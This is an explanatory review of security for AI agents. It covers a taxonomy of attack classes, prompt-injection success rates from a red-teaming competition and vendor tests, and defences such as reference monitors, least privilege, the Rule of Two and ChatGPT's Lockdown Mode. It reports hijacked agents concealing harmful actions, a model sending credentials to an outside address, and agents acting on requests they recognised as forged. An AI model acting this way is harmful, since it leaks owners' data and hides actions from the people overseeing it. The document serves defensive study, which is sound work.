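Truong-Le and colleagues published their review in November 2026, using sources available up to July. They searched academic databases, followed up references, and added security advisories and incident reports. They kept 98 of 186 candidate sources, requiring each to describe a concrete attack, or a safeguard against one, in enough technical detail. They excluded attacks that only made a model produce bad text.

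They then split the sources into separate attacks, counting two attacks as separate if they used different mechanisms or differed in something else basic, such as the attacker's access or the trigger. Changing only the wording or the target model did not count as a new attack. They put each attack in the class that best described its central mechanism.

| Class | Sources | Attacks | Share of attacks |
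|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, MCP and the calls agents make | 21 | 70 | 25% |
| Prompt injection | 38 | 57 | 20% |
| Skills and software supply chains | 17 | 51 | 18% |
| Memory and document collections | 21 | 34 | 12% |
| Computer-use and coding agents | 10 | 24 | 8% |
| Hidden behaviours set off by a trigger | 14 | 19 | 7% |
| Several agents working together | 12 | 18 | 6% |
| Manipulation of goals and plans | 4 | 11 | 4% |

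The table has no separate class for forged requests or stolen credentials, so it provides little information about attacks like those on Claude for Chrome and Binance.

Deciding what counts as one attack was difficult. Two people independently recorded 280 and 251 attacks from the sources, but only 164 appeared on both lists. They chose the same class for 79% of the 159 shared attacks whose classes could be compared. They settled the differences by going back to the sources. The classes therefore seem reasonably clear, but the total of 284 depends heavily on how the reviewers separated one attack from the next.

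The ranking also depends on what is counted. Attacks on tools come first by number of attacks, but prompt injection appears in nearly twice as many sources. A paper that lists many variants adds more to the attack count than one that studies a single attack in depth. The search affected the ranking too. The reviewers collected 50 candidate sources from their queries on skills and supply chains, but only eight from those on multi-agent attacks.

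These counts don't measure how often attacks happen, as Truong-Le and colleagues stress. Their collection mixes attacks seen in the wild with laboratory demonstrations and theoretical descriptions. Researchers choose topics that are new and practical to test, and criminals rarely publish their methods. Estimating real frequency would require counting all attacks, including unreported ones, on a known population of agents over a known period. The counts also don't measure harm, and a class with 11 published attacks could easily cause more of it than one with 70.

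An owner deciding what to protect is helped more by knowing what an attacker must control, and whose access he can then use, than by knowing how the attack works.

| Class | What the attacker must control | Whose access the attacker borrows |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading tool description | The description of a tool that somebody connects to the agent | The agent's, including its access to trusted tools |
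| Tool or skill that turns harmful after approval | The tool's server, or updates to the skill | The agent's, and that of the account running the code |
| Flaw in a tool's code | A program or message that can reach the tool | The tool's, without any need to fool the model |
| False entry in memory | Something the agent saves, or a document collection it searches | The agent's at the time it recalls the entry |
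| Forged request | A program that can reach the channel for the owner's requests | The owner's, through the agent |
| Stolen credential | A working password or token | The account's, with or without the agent |
| Misplaced trust between agents | One agent, or something that agent reads | That of the agent that finally acts |

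## How often do these attacks succeed?

Published success rates for attacks on AI agents range from zero to more than 90%. Some models resist attacks better than others, but the design of the test can matter far more. For example, nearly every attack on OpenAI's GPT-5 failed in one study published in March 2026, while most succeeded in another.

### The Gray Swan competition

The most informative public figures come from the hijacking competition in simulated workplaces, which the AI security company Gray Swan ran with government institutes and several of the developers whose models it tested. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic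 and Meta co-wrote the paper, but the organisers hid the models' names from participants, so the attackers had little chance to favour one company.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent's reply also concealed the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met this requirement. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts, and for Opus only about a quarter of those met it. The higher rates, which ignore concealment, are the relevant ones when an attacker doesn't need it. For example, a thief who wants a password may not care whether its owner finds out an hour later.

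The success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. Dziemian and colleagues divide the successes by all attempts, including those never submitted. Dividing by the 67,634 submitted attacks instead would give an overall rate of 12.8%.

They call their results an upper bound because participants knew more than a real outsider would, but the bound covers only single-turn attacks, since participants could not reply to the agent or build up an attack over several exchanges. The rates are also averages over people of very different skill, and a few skilled participants strongly influenced the results. An expert's own rate was probably higher than the average.

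Agents that called tools for jobs such as shopping, banking and healthcare were hijacked most often, in 4.8% of attempts. The rate was 3.1% for agents that operated a screen with mouse and keyboard, and 2.5% for coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, may have looked more like the models' safety training. There were large exceptions to this pattern, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was hijacked in 16.2% of attempts when it operated a screen, nearly twice its rate when it called tools.

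The organisers also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. One template, with small changes of wording, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker with an attack that works on a strong model therefore doesn't need to know which model an agent runs on.

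### Rates for newer models

The models in the competition all date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. In the rerun, 16% of the stored attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is an early sign of progress.

OpenAI publishes attack success rates in its system cards, the reports that developers issue with new models. In an August 2026 update, summarised in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% against GPT-5.6 Luna. In OpenAI's October figures, the newer GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13%, meaning that about 2.87% of attacks succeeded (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If OpenAI used the same tests both times, the rate for Sol models fell by about a quarter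 in two months.

Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, succeeded much less often, about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.01% against GPT-6 Sol. A company that advertises only its resistance to direct attacks therefore leaves out its weaker resistance to indirect ones, which matter more for an agent that reads strangers' email.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes the model as the company's most robust to that date on an external prompt injection benchmark. Such reports are not a sound basis for ranking OpenAI's models against Anthropic's, because the companies use different attacks and environments. According to TechRepublic, OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in its test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

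A very low attack success rate may also mean that the test has become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models score so well on the commonly used robustness tests that the scores no longer show which model is more robust. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, partly to replace those tests. Dziemian and colleagues point to earlier defences for which the reported attack success rate was zero until attackers adapted to them.

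The security company PromptArmor makes a similar point about Gemini 4 Carbon, a current Google model. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports that its benchmark is the only known one in which any attack on that model has succeeded. The benchmark uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor has a commercial reason to advertise a hard test. If the claim is right, though, the zero success rates in other tests of Gemini 4 Carbon reflect the limits of those tests more than the model's resistance to attack.

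### Repeated attempts

A rate of 0.5% sounds reassuring, but an attacker can usually try again at almost no cost. Suppose that every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and that attempts are independent, so that the result of one gives no information about the next. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At 0.5% per attempt, the chance that 200 attempts all fail is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The same formula gives these figures for the competition's best and worst models and for GPT-6 Sol:

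| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5, competition) | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 2.87% (GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's tests) | 25% | 77% | 99.7% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, competition) | 59% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The table is an illustration and not a forecast, because real attempts are not independent. In the competition, participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, an average of 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one attack would have succeeded in about 30 scenarios on average, but this happened in only 13. Participants did not spread their attempts evenly, which may account for part of the gap, but some scenarios were evidently much harder than others.

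Anthropic measured how often repeated attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model it has since superseded, and VentureBeat reported the results. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% after 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards. That is a large increase, but smaller than it would be if the attempts were independent, in which case the chance would reach 86% after ten. In a constrained coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards.

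The formula can also underestimate an attacker's chances, because attackers learn from failures and can reuse attacks that succeed. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had succeeded against a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked on that model again. Successes in the competition also kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. On the other hand, a mail provider or developer that notices a flood of strange messages can block the sender, a risk that participants did not face.

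Whether attempts are independent matters less for an attacker with many targets. If he sends one message to each of 10,000 agents, and the average chance of success is 0.5%, he will hijack 50 on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. But independence affects how far the actual number is likely to be from 50. If all 10,000 agents run the same model with the same settings, one message might hijack a great many of them or none.

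### A study in which most attacks worked

The much higher rates come from a study of what agents do with powerful permissions. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) connected agents to ten existing MCP servers, which offered 122 tools in total for managing things like cloud computers, databases, email and files. A model wrote 100 legitimate requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each, and 50 malicious requests to steal or destroy data, disrupt infrastructure, tamper with the user's work or use up resources.

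The researchers paired every legitimate request with five randomly chosen malicious ones, giving 500 cases for each model in each of two modes. In ReAct mode, the agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last, as in the ordinary agent loop. In Plan-and-Execute mode, it writes a complete plan before it starts.

| Model | ReAct | Plan-and-Execute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
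| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

GPT-5 was also tested in the Gray Swan competition, where it carried out the harmful action in no more than about 3% of attempts. A difference of that size must come mainly from the tests rather than the model.

The competition's count includes every failed experiment by hundreds of people, many of them beginners. Zhang and colleagues used a fixed set of 50 attacks that had already gone through some quality control. Their software discarded combinations of servers that could not support a coherent request, then rewrote each malicious request to include a plausible reason and suit its context. The competition also confined attackers to places that an outsider could realistically write to. Zhang and colleagues give less detail about where the malicious text appeared,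 and say only that the system could insert it at random or at a chosen stage.

Tampering with the user's work had the highest success rate of the harmful actions in most of the tests. It included fairly mild acts such as mislabelling unfinished tasks. Agents were more likely to ask for confirmation before an irreversible act such as deleting a database, especially in the planning mode. But attempts to destroy data still succeeded at least 72% of the time with every model in both modes. Zhang and colleagues added no defences because they wanted to measure what the models would do unaided.

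Nobody has measured how much each of these differences contributes. The sample is also effectively smaller than 500 cases, because each of the 50 malicious requests appears about ten times per model and mode. A different set of 50 might have given quite different rates. The 90% figure is best read as what can happen when well-disguised requests reach a model with powerful permissions and no other safeguards. It is not an estimate of how often a stranger's email would succeed.

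Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to manipulate in the ReAct mode because they follow complex instructions better, but results from four models are weak evidence for this. Across the competition's 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found a weak tendency for more capable models to be harder to manipulate. It was not statistically significant, and they think a developer's training methods matter more than general ability. The comparison between the two modes is more useful. Planning first lowered the attack success rate by 20 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 19 for GPT-5, though it did not help DeepSeek-v3. However, an agent with a fixed plan is less able to handle surprises.

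### Training on more attacks

Developers commonly make a model more resistant by running automated attacks against it and training it on the ones that succeed. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes research from November which found that collecting more of these attacks did not give better protection.

Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology used two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on Qwen3-4B, a small model. PISmith succeeded in 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had been trained on. In the worst case, 47.5% of attacks succeeded against the copy trained on PISmith's larger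 collection, and 27.5% succeeded against the other copy.

Those percentages are 19 and 11 tasks out of 40, which the researchers chose because simple attacks already worked on them. The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups they tried. Both copies were trained on attacks, so the result doesn't show that such training is worse than none. The two collections also came from different tools, so the effect of quantity can't be isolated.

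The researchers think the cause is repetition. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it in new words. Both tools contain a check meant to encourage variety, but it measures differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy it by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of versions of a few tricks may learn to resist those tricks and little else. According to *AutoPI* (2026), another paper from November, most earlier attack tools are designed for a high success rate and few queries, without variety as an explicit goal.

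The Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH team built PIPETTE, a system that rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average on AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks. Attackers who could keep rewriting their text for about 250 tries still succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks. Zorz's lesson for buyers is that a vendor that says it tested an agent against thousands of successful attacks should also be able to say how many different techniques they represent.

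### Attacks outside laboratories

None of these studies measures how often criminals succeed. The evidence on that is poor, and much of it comes from companies that sell protection. For example, *Fooling AI Agents*, from Unit 42, the research arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, reports indirect prompt injections found on real web pages. Planted instructions on a public page prove that someone attempted an attack, but only records from the agents that visited the page could show whether any of them followed the instructions.

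Cross says IBM, which also sells security services, estimates that a breach through prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. Even if the estimate is accurate, an average cost per breach doesn't show how many breaches occur.

Few cases are known outside vendors' reports. Kim and colleagues list some real incidents, but many of the best-documented attacks on commercial products, including EchoLeak and ReLeak, were demonstrations by researchers. This weakly suggests that successful criminal attacks were still uncommon in 2026, but a hijacked agent can conceal what it did, so some victims may never learn they were attacked.

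## How does restricting access limit the damage?

Even a model that resists 99.5% of attacks is likely to fail eventually against someone who keeps trying, so its owner also has to consider what a successful attack can do. Access restrictions limit the data, tools, credentials or destinations a model can use, and software outside the model enforces them. They don't make the model harder to fool, but they reduce the harm it can cause when fooled.

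### Why a limit outside the model holds

Developers can put a check, which security engineers call a reference monitor, between the model, which only emits text, and the program that turns the text into an action. When the email assistant's model emits a call to send a message, the check compares the call with a policy, such as a list of permitted recipients, and passes it on or refuses it. The hostile email that fooled the model doesn't affect this comparison, because the check uses only the recipient's address. An attacker needs a flaw in the check or the policy to get past it, and engineers can inspect and test both.

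Training acts earlier, by making the model less likely to emit the harmful call. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, distinguishes what an agent tends to do from what it is able to do. It describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into running a prompt that looked like routine setup work but also asked Claude to send cloud login credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Its training did little to prevent this because the request came from the user, whose instructions Claude is supposed to follow. According to Anthropic, only limits on the environment work in such a case, either keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach or blocking the outgoing connection.

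A model may recognise a deception and still act on it. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) examined 509 cases in which models carried out a requested action. In 25 of them, the model stated in the same response that the claim behind the request was forged. This weakness depends on the model, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not act after detecting a forgery.

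In practice, training still stops many attacks. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most known attempts to steal information through ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. For the rest, separate software tries to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, and either asks the user to approve the transfer or blocks it. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer gives the worker rules but expects some customers to deceive the worker, so its systems also cap the refunds a customer can get.

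*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) measured separately how often attacks fooled a model and how often they then succeeded. It tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 13 tasks with planted instructions. Behind the strictest of four monitors, the smaller model proposed the attacker's call in 64% of 156 episodes, but the monitor let the attack through in only 1.3%. For the larger model, the rates were 84% and 7.7%.

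All the attacks that got through came from one task, in which the agent had to write a status report and the attacker wanted the report to be false. The agent needed permission to write the report, and the monitor could not check whether the report was true. For the larger model, attacks got through in 12 of 156 episodes (7.7%), which were all the episodes of that task.

A defence that relied on the model, in which the software marked outside text as untrusted and had the model screen it for attacks, did even better in one case. No attack on the larger model succeeded, though 10% still succeeded on the smaller one. But these attacks were fixed in advance. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) describes a study in which attackers could adapt to 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although attack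 success rates near zero had originally been reported for most of them. Aljumaily and colleagues' percentages also don't apply to today's leading models, which are much harder to fool. The argument for a monitor still holds, because even a model that always obeyed the attacker could do only what the policy allowed.

### Five levels of least privilege

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) applies least privilege to agents at five levels: which tools an agent can see, whether it may call a tool at the current step, what arguments it may pass, what data comes back, and what authority a sub-agent inherits.

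Most agents get every connected tool for the whole session, according to *PRISM* (2026). This means developers don't have to decide what each task needs, but an assistant that only has to summarise mail can then also send it. PRISM removes tools, checks whether an agent can still complete its task, and groups the necessary tools into roles. It then assigns each new task a role before the agent starts work, based only on the task's description, so text planted in an email can't add tools later. By the paper's own measure, the blast radius fell from 100% with every tool available to 15.9%, and agents completed 78.2% of tasks.

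Hiding tools doesn't help when the task needs a dangerous one. The second level restricts when the agent can use a tool. Reading a confidential file and sending an email may each be harmless, but sending an email after reading the file may not be. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a policy called a fence. Once the agent has read untrusted content, a monitor denies any call the model makes to certain tools.

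The paper proves that if a fence permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call, the attacker gains no more than he would from an agent following a plan written from the user's request alone. The proof assumes that each injection is a single call. Such a fence would severely restrict the email assistant, which could not send anything after opening a stranger's email, even a reply to it.

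Limits on arguments are more precise because they can cover the recipient of a message, the location of a file or the amount of a payment. The assistant might be allowed to email only the colleague who asked about the budget meeting, so an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger would fail. Aljumaily and colleagues compared a list of permitted tools with three monitors that also checked arguments. The strictest monitor tied each call to the user's task and restricted the flow of confidential data. The table shows the share of episodes in which the attacker achieved their goal.

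| Limit | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| List of permitted tools | 42% | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 9% | 22% |
| Limits tied to the task | 1% | 8% |

The simple and hardened checks performed about equally because the planted instructions used undisguised arguments. A real attacker might disguise them, for example by adding an extra address to a list of recipients. When Aljumaily and colleagues tested each monitor alone against 33 effective variants of the attacks, the tool list let through 27, the simple checks 18, the hardened checks six and the task-bound limits one. Protection therefore depends heavily on how well developers write the check.

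Anthropic corrected a rule of this kind in 2026. As Willison explains, Claude's chat product has a tool for opening web pages, which was meant to accept only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. This was meant to stop the model from putting private data in a made-up address and so sending it to whoever runs the site. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul showed that a hostile site could use a series of these links to learn a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed this by no longer letting the tool follow such links, which doesn't depend on making the model harder to fool.

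The fourth level is the amount of data a tool returns. A search for the date of the budget meeting could return 50 messages, one message or just the date. An attacker can't extract data from the context if the tool never returned it. Surapani and colleagues include removing sensitive fields from a result before the model receives it. Limits on each tool can still miss what an agent learns by combining tools. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft warns against judging each of an agent's connections separately. An agent that can use a company's mail, documents, support tickets and source code can combine information from all of them and take actions that nobody approved as a whole. Surapani and colleagues count limits on such combinations among the main unsolved problems.

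Limits on delegation address the earlier case of a mail agent that passes a hostile request to an agent that pays bills. In Surapani and colleagues' version, a user asks an agent to summarise invoices, which requires only read permission. The agent finds a planted payment request and hands it to a finance sub-agent without passing on the read-only limit. The payment service then accepts the sub-agent's valid credential. One remedy is a credential that each agent can narrow before handing it on, for example by adding a time limit or a permitted recipient, but versions designed for agents are still early proposals. Someone also has to translate a request such as "triage these tickets" into precise permissions, and policies written for each task are meant to do this.

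Checks on calls and their arguments work only if a call has a clear meaning. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that agents which operate a computer, browser or phone often don't fit designs that rely on these checks. A call to an email tool names the recipient, but a mouse click may give only a position on the screen. Owners of these agents have to rely more on limits on the whole environment the agent runs in.

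### Sandboxes, credentials and destinations

A sandbox can contain an agent's own commands as well as a third party's tool. Anthropic uses the operating system to limit which files and network connections Claude Code's commands can use. The limits also apply to any program those commands start, so the agent can't avoid them by writing a script.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends issuing credentials that expire soon and work only for a particular task and service, which limits what a thief can do with them and for how long. An agent may not need the real credential at all. For example, Meta's Muse uses substitute tokens instead of passwords or payment details, as the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi reported in September.

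A list of permitted destinations blocks connections to all other addresses, including a server the attacker has set up. Anthropic advises thinking of each entry as a "capability grant", because it lets the agent use every function available at that address.

### From the lethal trifecta to the Rule of Two

Reviewing dozens of permissions is hard, and people who connect their own tools to an agent seldom do it. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers them a simpler test: whether an agent combines private data, text from outsiders and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents data theft, however persuasive the outsiders' text is. Willison considers the ability to send data out the easiest to remove without making an agent much less useful, and OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT takes this approach.

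The trifecta covers only the theft of data. An attacker who wants an agent to delete files or approve a payment doesn't need to send any data out. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, extends the trifecta to cover these attacks. It also borrows from Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a guideline for programmers on the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium's rule allows code to combine at most two of three risks: untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

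Meta applies the same idea to an agent's session. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside.

Meta wants an agent to be supervised, for example through human approval, if its task needs all three properties and it can't start a new session with an empty context. Willison welcomed the rule because property C covers changing state as well as communicating externally.

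The email assistant normally has all three properties. Meta's spam attack needs property A to reach the model, B to find the private mail and C to send it to the attacker. If the assistant is allowed only two of these properties, the attack fails at the step that needs the third.

With B and C, the assistant can read private mail and send messages, but it processes mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends. The spam never enters the context, so the model has no hostile instruction to follow. However, the assistant can't help with mail from anyone new, including a customer making a first enquiry. The filter also has to cover searches of old mail, which may contain messages from strangers. An attacker who takes over a trusted friend's account can still send the assistant hostile instructions.

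With A and C, the assistant can receive mail from anyone and send it freely, but it has no access to private data or sensitive systems. Meta's example is a test environment. Planted text may still fool the model, but it can't reach anything worth stealing. This combination works poorly for an email assistant, which could no longer search the inbox for the date of the budget meeting.

With A and B, the assistant can read everything, but sends messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An attacker's instructions may still make the model gather private mail, but it can't send that mail to the attacker. The owner keeps summaries and search, and loses only automatic replies to people outside the trusted list. For most owners this is probably the best of the three. But C also includes changes inside the mailbox. An assistant that can mark messages as read could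 still hide a contract deadline, as in the Gray Swan competition, so the owner would have to restrict that tool too.

In a later addition to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that Meta's diagram of the rule labelled the combination of A and C "safe". An agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. For instance, an attacker could use the email assistant to send spam from its owner's address. Willison admitted that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple.

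An agent may change from one pair to another during a session, provided an attack still can't complete the chain. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the internet with A and C. When it gains access to internal systems, it loses its ability to communicate and does not get it back. The switch has to be one-way because hostile text from a web page may still be in the context, and could cause the agent to leak private data if it were able to communicate again.

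Meta acknowledges that the rule is not enough for security. The rule isn't meant to cover agents' mistakes, excessive privileges, the spread of spam, or less serious results of prompt injection, such as a false statement in an answer. A design that satisfies the rule can also fail if a user confirms a warning without thinking. Some popular uses fit the rule badly, such as background work where asking a person for approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

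Meta therefore describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege. Least privilege would distinguish between an assistant that can read one folder and one that can read a company's entire archive, but the rule does not, because both have property B.

### Reachable surface, blast radius and maximum completed effect

OpenAI's August 2026 guide for companies defines three terms for comparing how much harm different agents could do. An agent's reachable surface is all the data, systems and destinations it can access, and every action it can take. Its effective blast radius is the harm it could still do under the enforced limits. Its maximum completed effect is the most consequential result it can produce before someone or something else must make an independent decision.

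OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts responses, which means it can read sensitive records and prepare messages to outsiders. Requiring approval before a message goes out limits what the agent can do through messages. But the agent has still read the records, and their contents may escape through another permitted route. OpenAI therefore advises limiting both the data the agent can read and the ways it can send data out.

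Its coding example combines several limits. A developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a private code repository. The agent is allowed to read the code, run approved tests and submit its fix as a draft pull request. The repository contains instructions to install an unapproved software package and disable a security test. If the model follows them, rules on packages and on the repository should block the unsafe changes. Limits on outgoing connections help contain the attempt, and the agent can propose a fix but lacks permission to merge it into the project.

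The agent may still waste time or propose a harmful change, which is its remaining blast radius. By OpenAI's definition, the most it can complete in the repository is a draft pull request, because merging takes a separate decision. If the agent could also merge and deploy its own work, the same text might fool the model into putting the attacker's package into a product that customers use. OpenAI gives the difference between an attempted action and a completed impact as the reason for analysing threats this way.

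An attack success rate can obscure this difference in harm. Aljumaily and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the model always obeyed the attacker, and they scored the worst action in each episode from 0 to 10. With only a list of permitted tools, the attacker caused an unauthorised action in 92% of episodes, and the average harm score was 7.08. With limits tied to the task, the attacker succeeded in 23% of episodes, but the average score was 0.69 and no episode included a severe action. The researchers assumed these scores and based them on the tool used, not the content, so every written file scores 3, even a false report that the pressure in an industrial plant is normal.

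## How much usefulness is lost when access is cut?

Access restrictions block some legitimate work along with the attacks, and ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode gives an idea of how much. It turns off most of the ways ChatGPT can send data out, an ability that falls under property C in Meta's Rule of Two. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

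### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) lists the features that Lockdown Mode removes or limits, and its help page, *Lockdown Mode*, adds detail on what remains.

| Feature | What the user loses | Leak route that closes |
|---|---|---|
| Live web browsing | Current pages. ChatGPT can use only cached copies, which may be stale or missing | A request to an outside server, with private data in the address |
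| Images in answers | Pictures from the web | A request for an image, which can carry data in the same way |
| File downloads | Files that ChatGPT would fetch for data analysis | A download request to an attacker's server |
| Canvas networking | Network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing space | Code that sends data out |
| Agent Mode | Tasks that ChatGPT carries out on websites | Actions on live sites, such as filling in a form |
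| Deep Research, including shopping research | Long research tasks | The many web requests such a task makes |
| Live connectors | Up-to-date data from connected services, and many changes to them | A message or record that an attacker can read |

The table's route for browsing comes from OpenAI, which explains that opening a cached page sends nothing to an outside server because the copy is already on OpenAI's network. The route for images comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*. The other routes are inferred from what the features do.

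Users keep ChatGPT's memory, file uploads and image generation, and the setting doesn't affect network access in Codex. Users can make up for some of the lost features manually. For example, someone who wants ChatGPT to analyse a spreadsheet from a website can download the file and upload it.

In company accounts, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable every connected app, because some essential work depends on these apps. Administrators choose which apps and actions stay available. OpenAI advises them to let an app write or change something only if they are confident that no untrusted person can see the result.

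In February, OpenAI said the setting was meant for a small group with high security needs, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and was "not necessary for most users". The June update is slightly broader and also includes times when people are willing to give up features for stricter protection. Personal users can turn the setting off for a single chat, which is more convenient but reopens the leak routes for that chat.

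The Next Web concludes that ChatGPT loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful. That seems fair, but the loss depends heavily on the user. A lawyer who uses ChatGPT to edit uploaded contracts would hardly notice the change, while someone who uses it to book travel would find it almost useless. A list of missing features doesn't show what share of ordinary work would fail, so researchers measure this by running the same tasks with and without a restriction.

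### AgentDojo and its tool filter

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that researchers still use widely for this purpose. It has 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It also has 629 attack tests, each of which pairs one of these tasks with an attacker's goal, such as sending a security code to a stranger. The benchmark uses ordinary code to check the agent's answer and the final state of the simulated accounts, because the attacker's planted text might also fool a model used as the judge.

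One of the defences they tested was a tool filter. The model receives the user's request and the list of available tools, and picks the ones the task needs. The software then withholds the rest for the whole task. As in PRISM, this selection happens before the agent reads any outside content.

With GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, the filter cut the attack success rate from 47.7% to 7.5% and raised utility under attack from 50.0% to 56.3%. Preventing a hijacking can raise utility under attack because AgentDojo counts a task as solved only if the agent completes it without any harmful side effects.

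The filter suited AgentDojo well because, in many of the test cases, the user's task only required reading something, while the attacker needed the agent to send or change something. In 17% of cases, the tools for the legitimate task were also enough for the attack, so the filter offered no protection. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that the filter would also fail when nobody can list the tools in advance because the result of one step determines what the agent has to do next.

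More precise limits reduced usefulness more in a later test on the same benchmark. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, used the published logs of GPT-4o's runs to work out which calls various limits would have stopped. On 76 of the tasks, AgentDojo's own filter allowed 6.5% of attacks to succeed, compared with 45.7% without a defence, and agents completed as many legitimate tasks as they did without it. In Shavit's strictest design, a model wrote a plan from the user's request, listing the permitted tools, some of their arguments and the order of the steps. This design reduced attack success to 3.3% but flagged at least one call in 40% of legitimate tasks.

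Most of the protection came from the list of tools, and the rules about order caused the most false alarms. Shavit therefore dropped the rules about order and let the agent look up the user's own data freely, since an attacker gains little from a lookup unless the agent then sends or changes something. This version blocked a call in 8.8% of legitimate tasks, and 4.3% of attacks succeeded. It interrupted 27.6% of legitimate tasks if calls it only flagged as suspicious are also counted. A second model, which reviewed the doubtful calls without reading any outside content, reduced this to 21.1%. The review took about 3.6 seconds per call and released none of the harmful calls.

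These percentages come from replaying old logs. An agent that was refused during live work might find another permitted way to finish, so the percentages are better evidence of which limits cause the most trouble than of how many tasks would fail. The security figures are also dated. In a small live test, Shavit tried the benchmark's attack on a current agent, and it never succeeded, even without a defence.

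### Tasks that cannot be planned in advance

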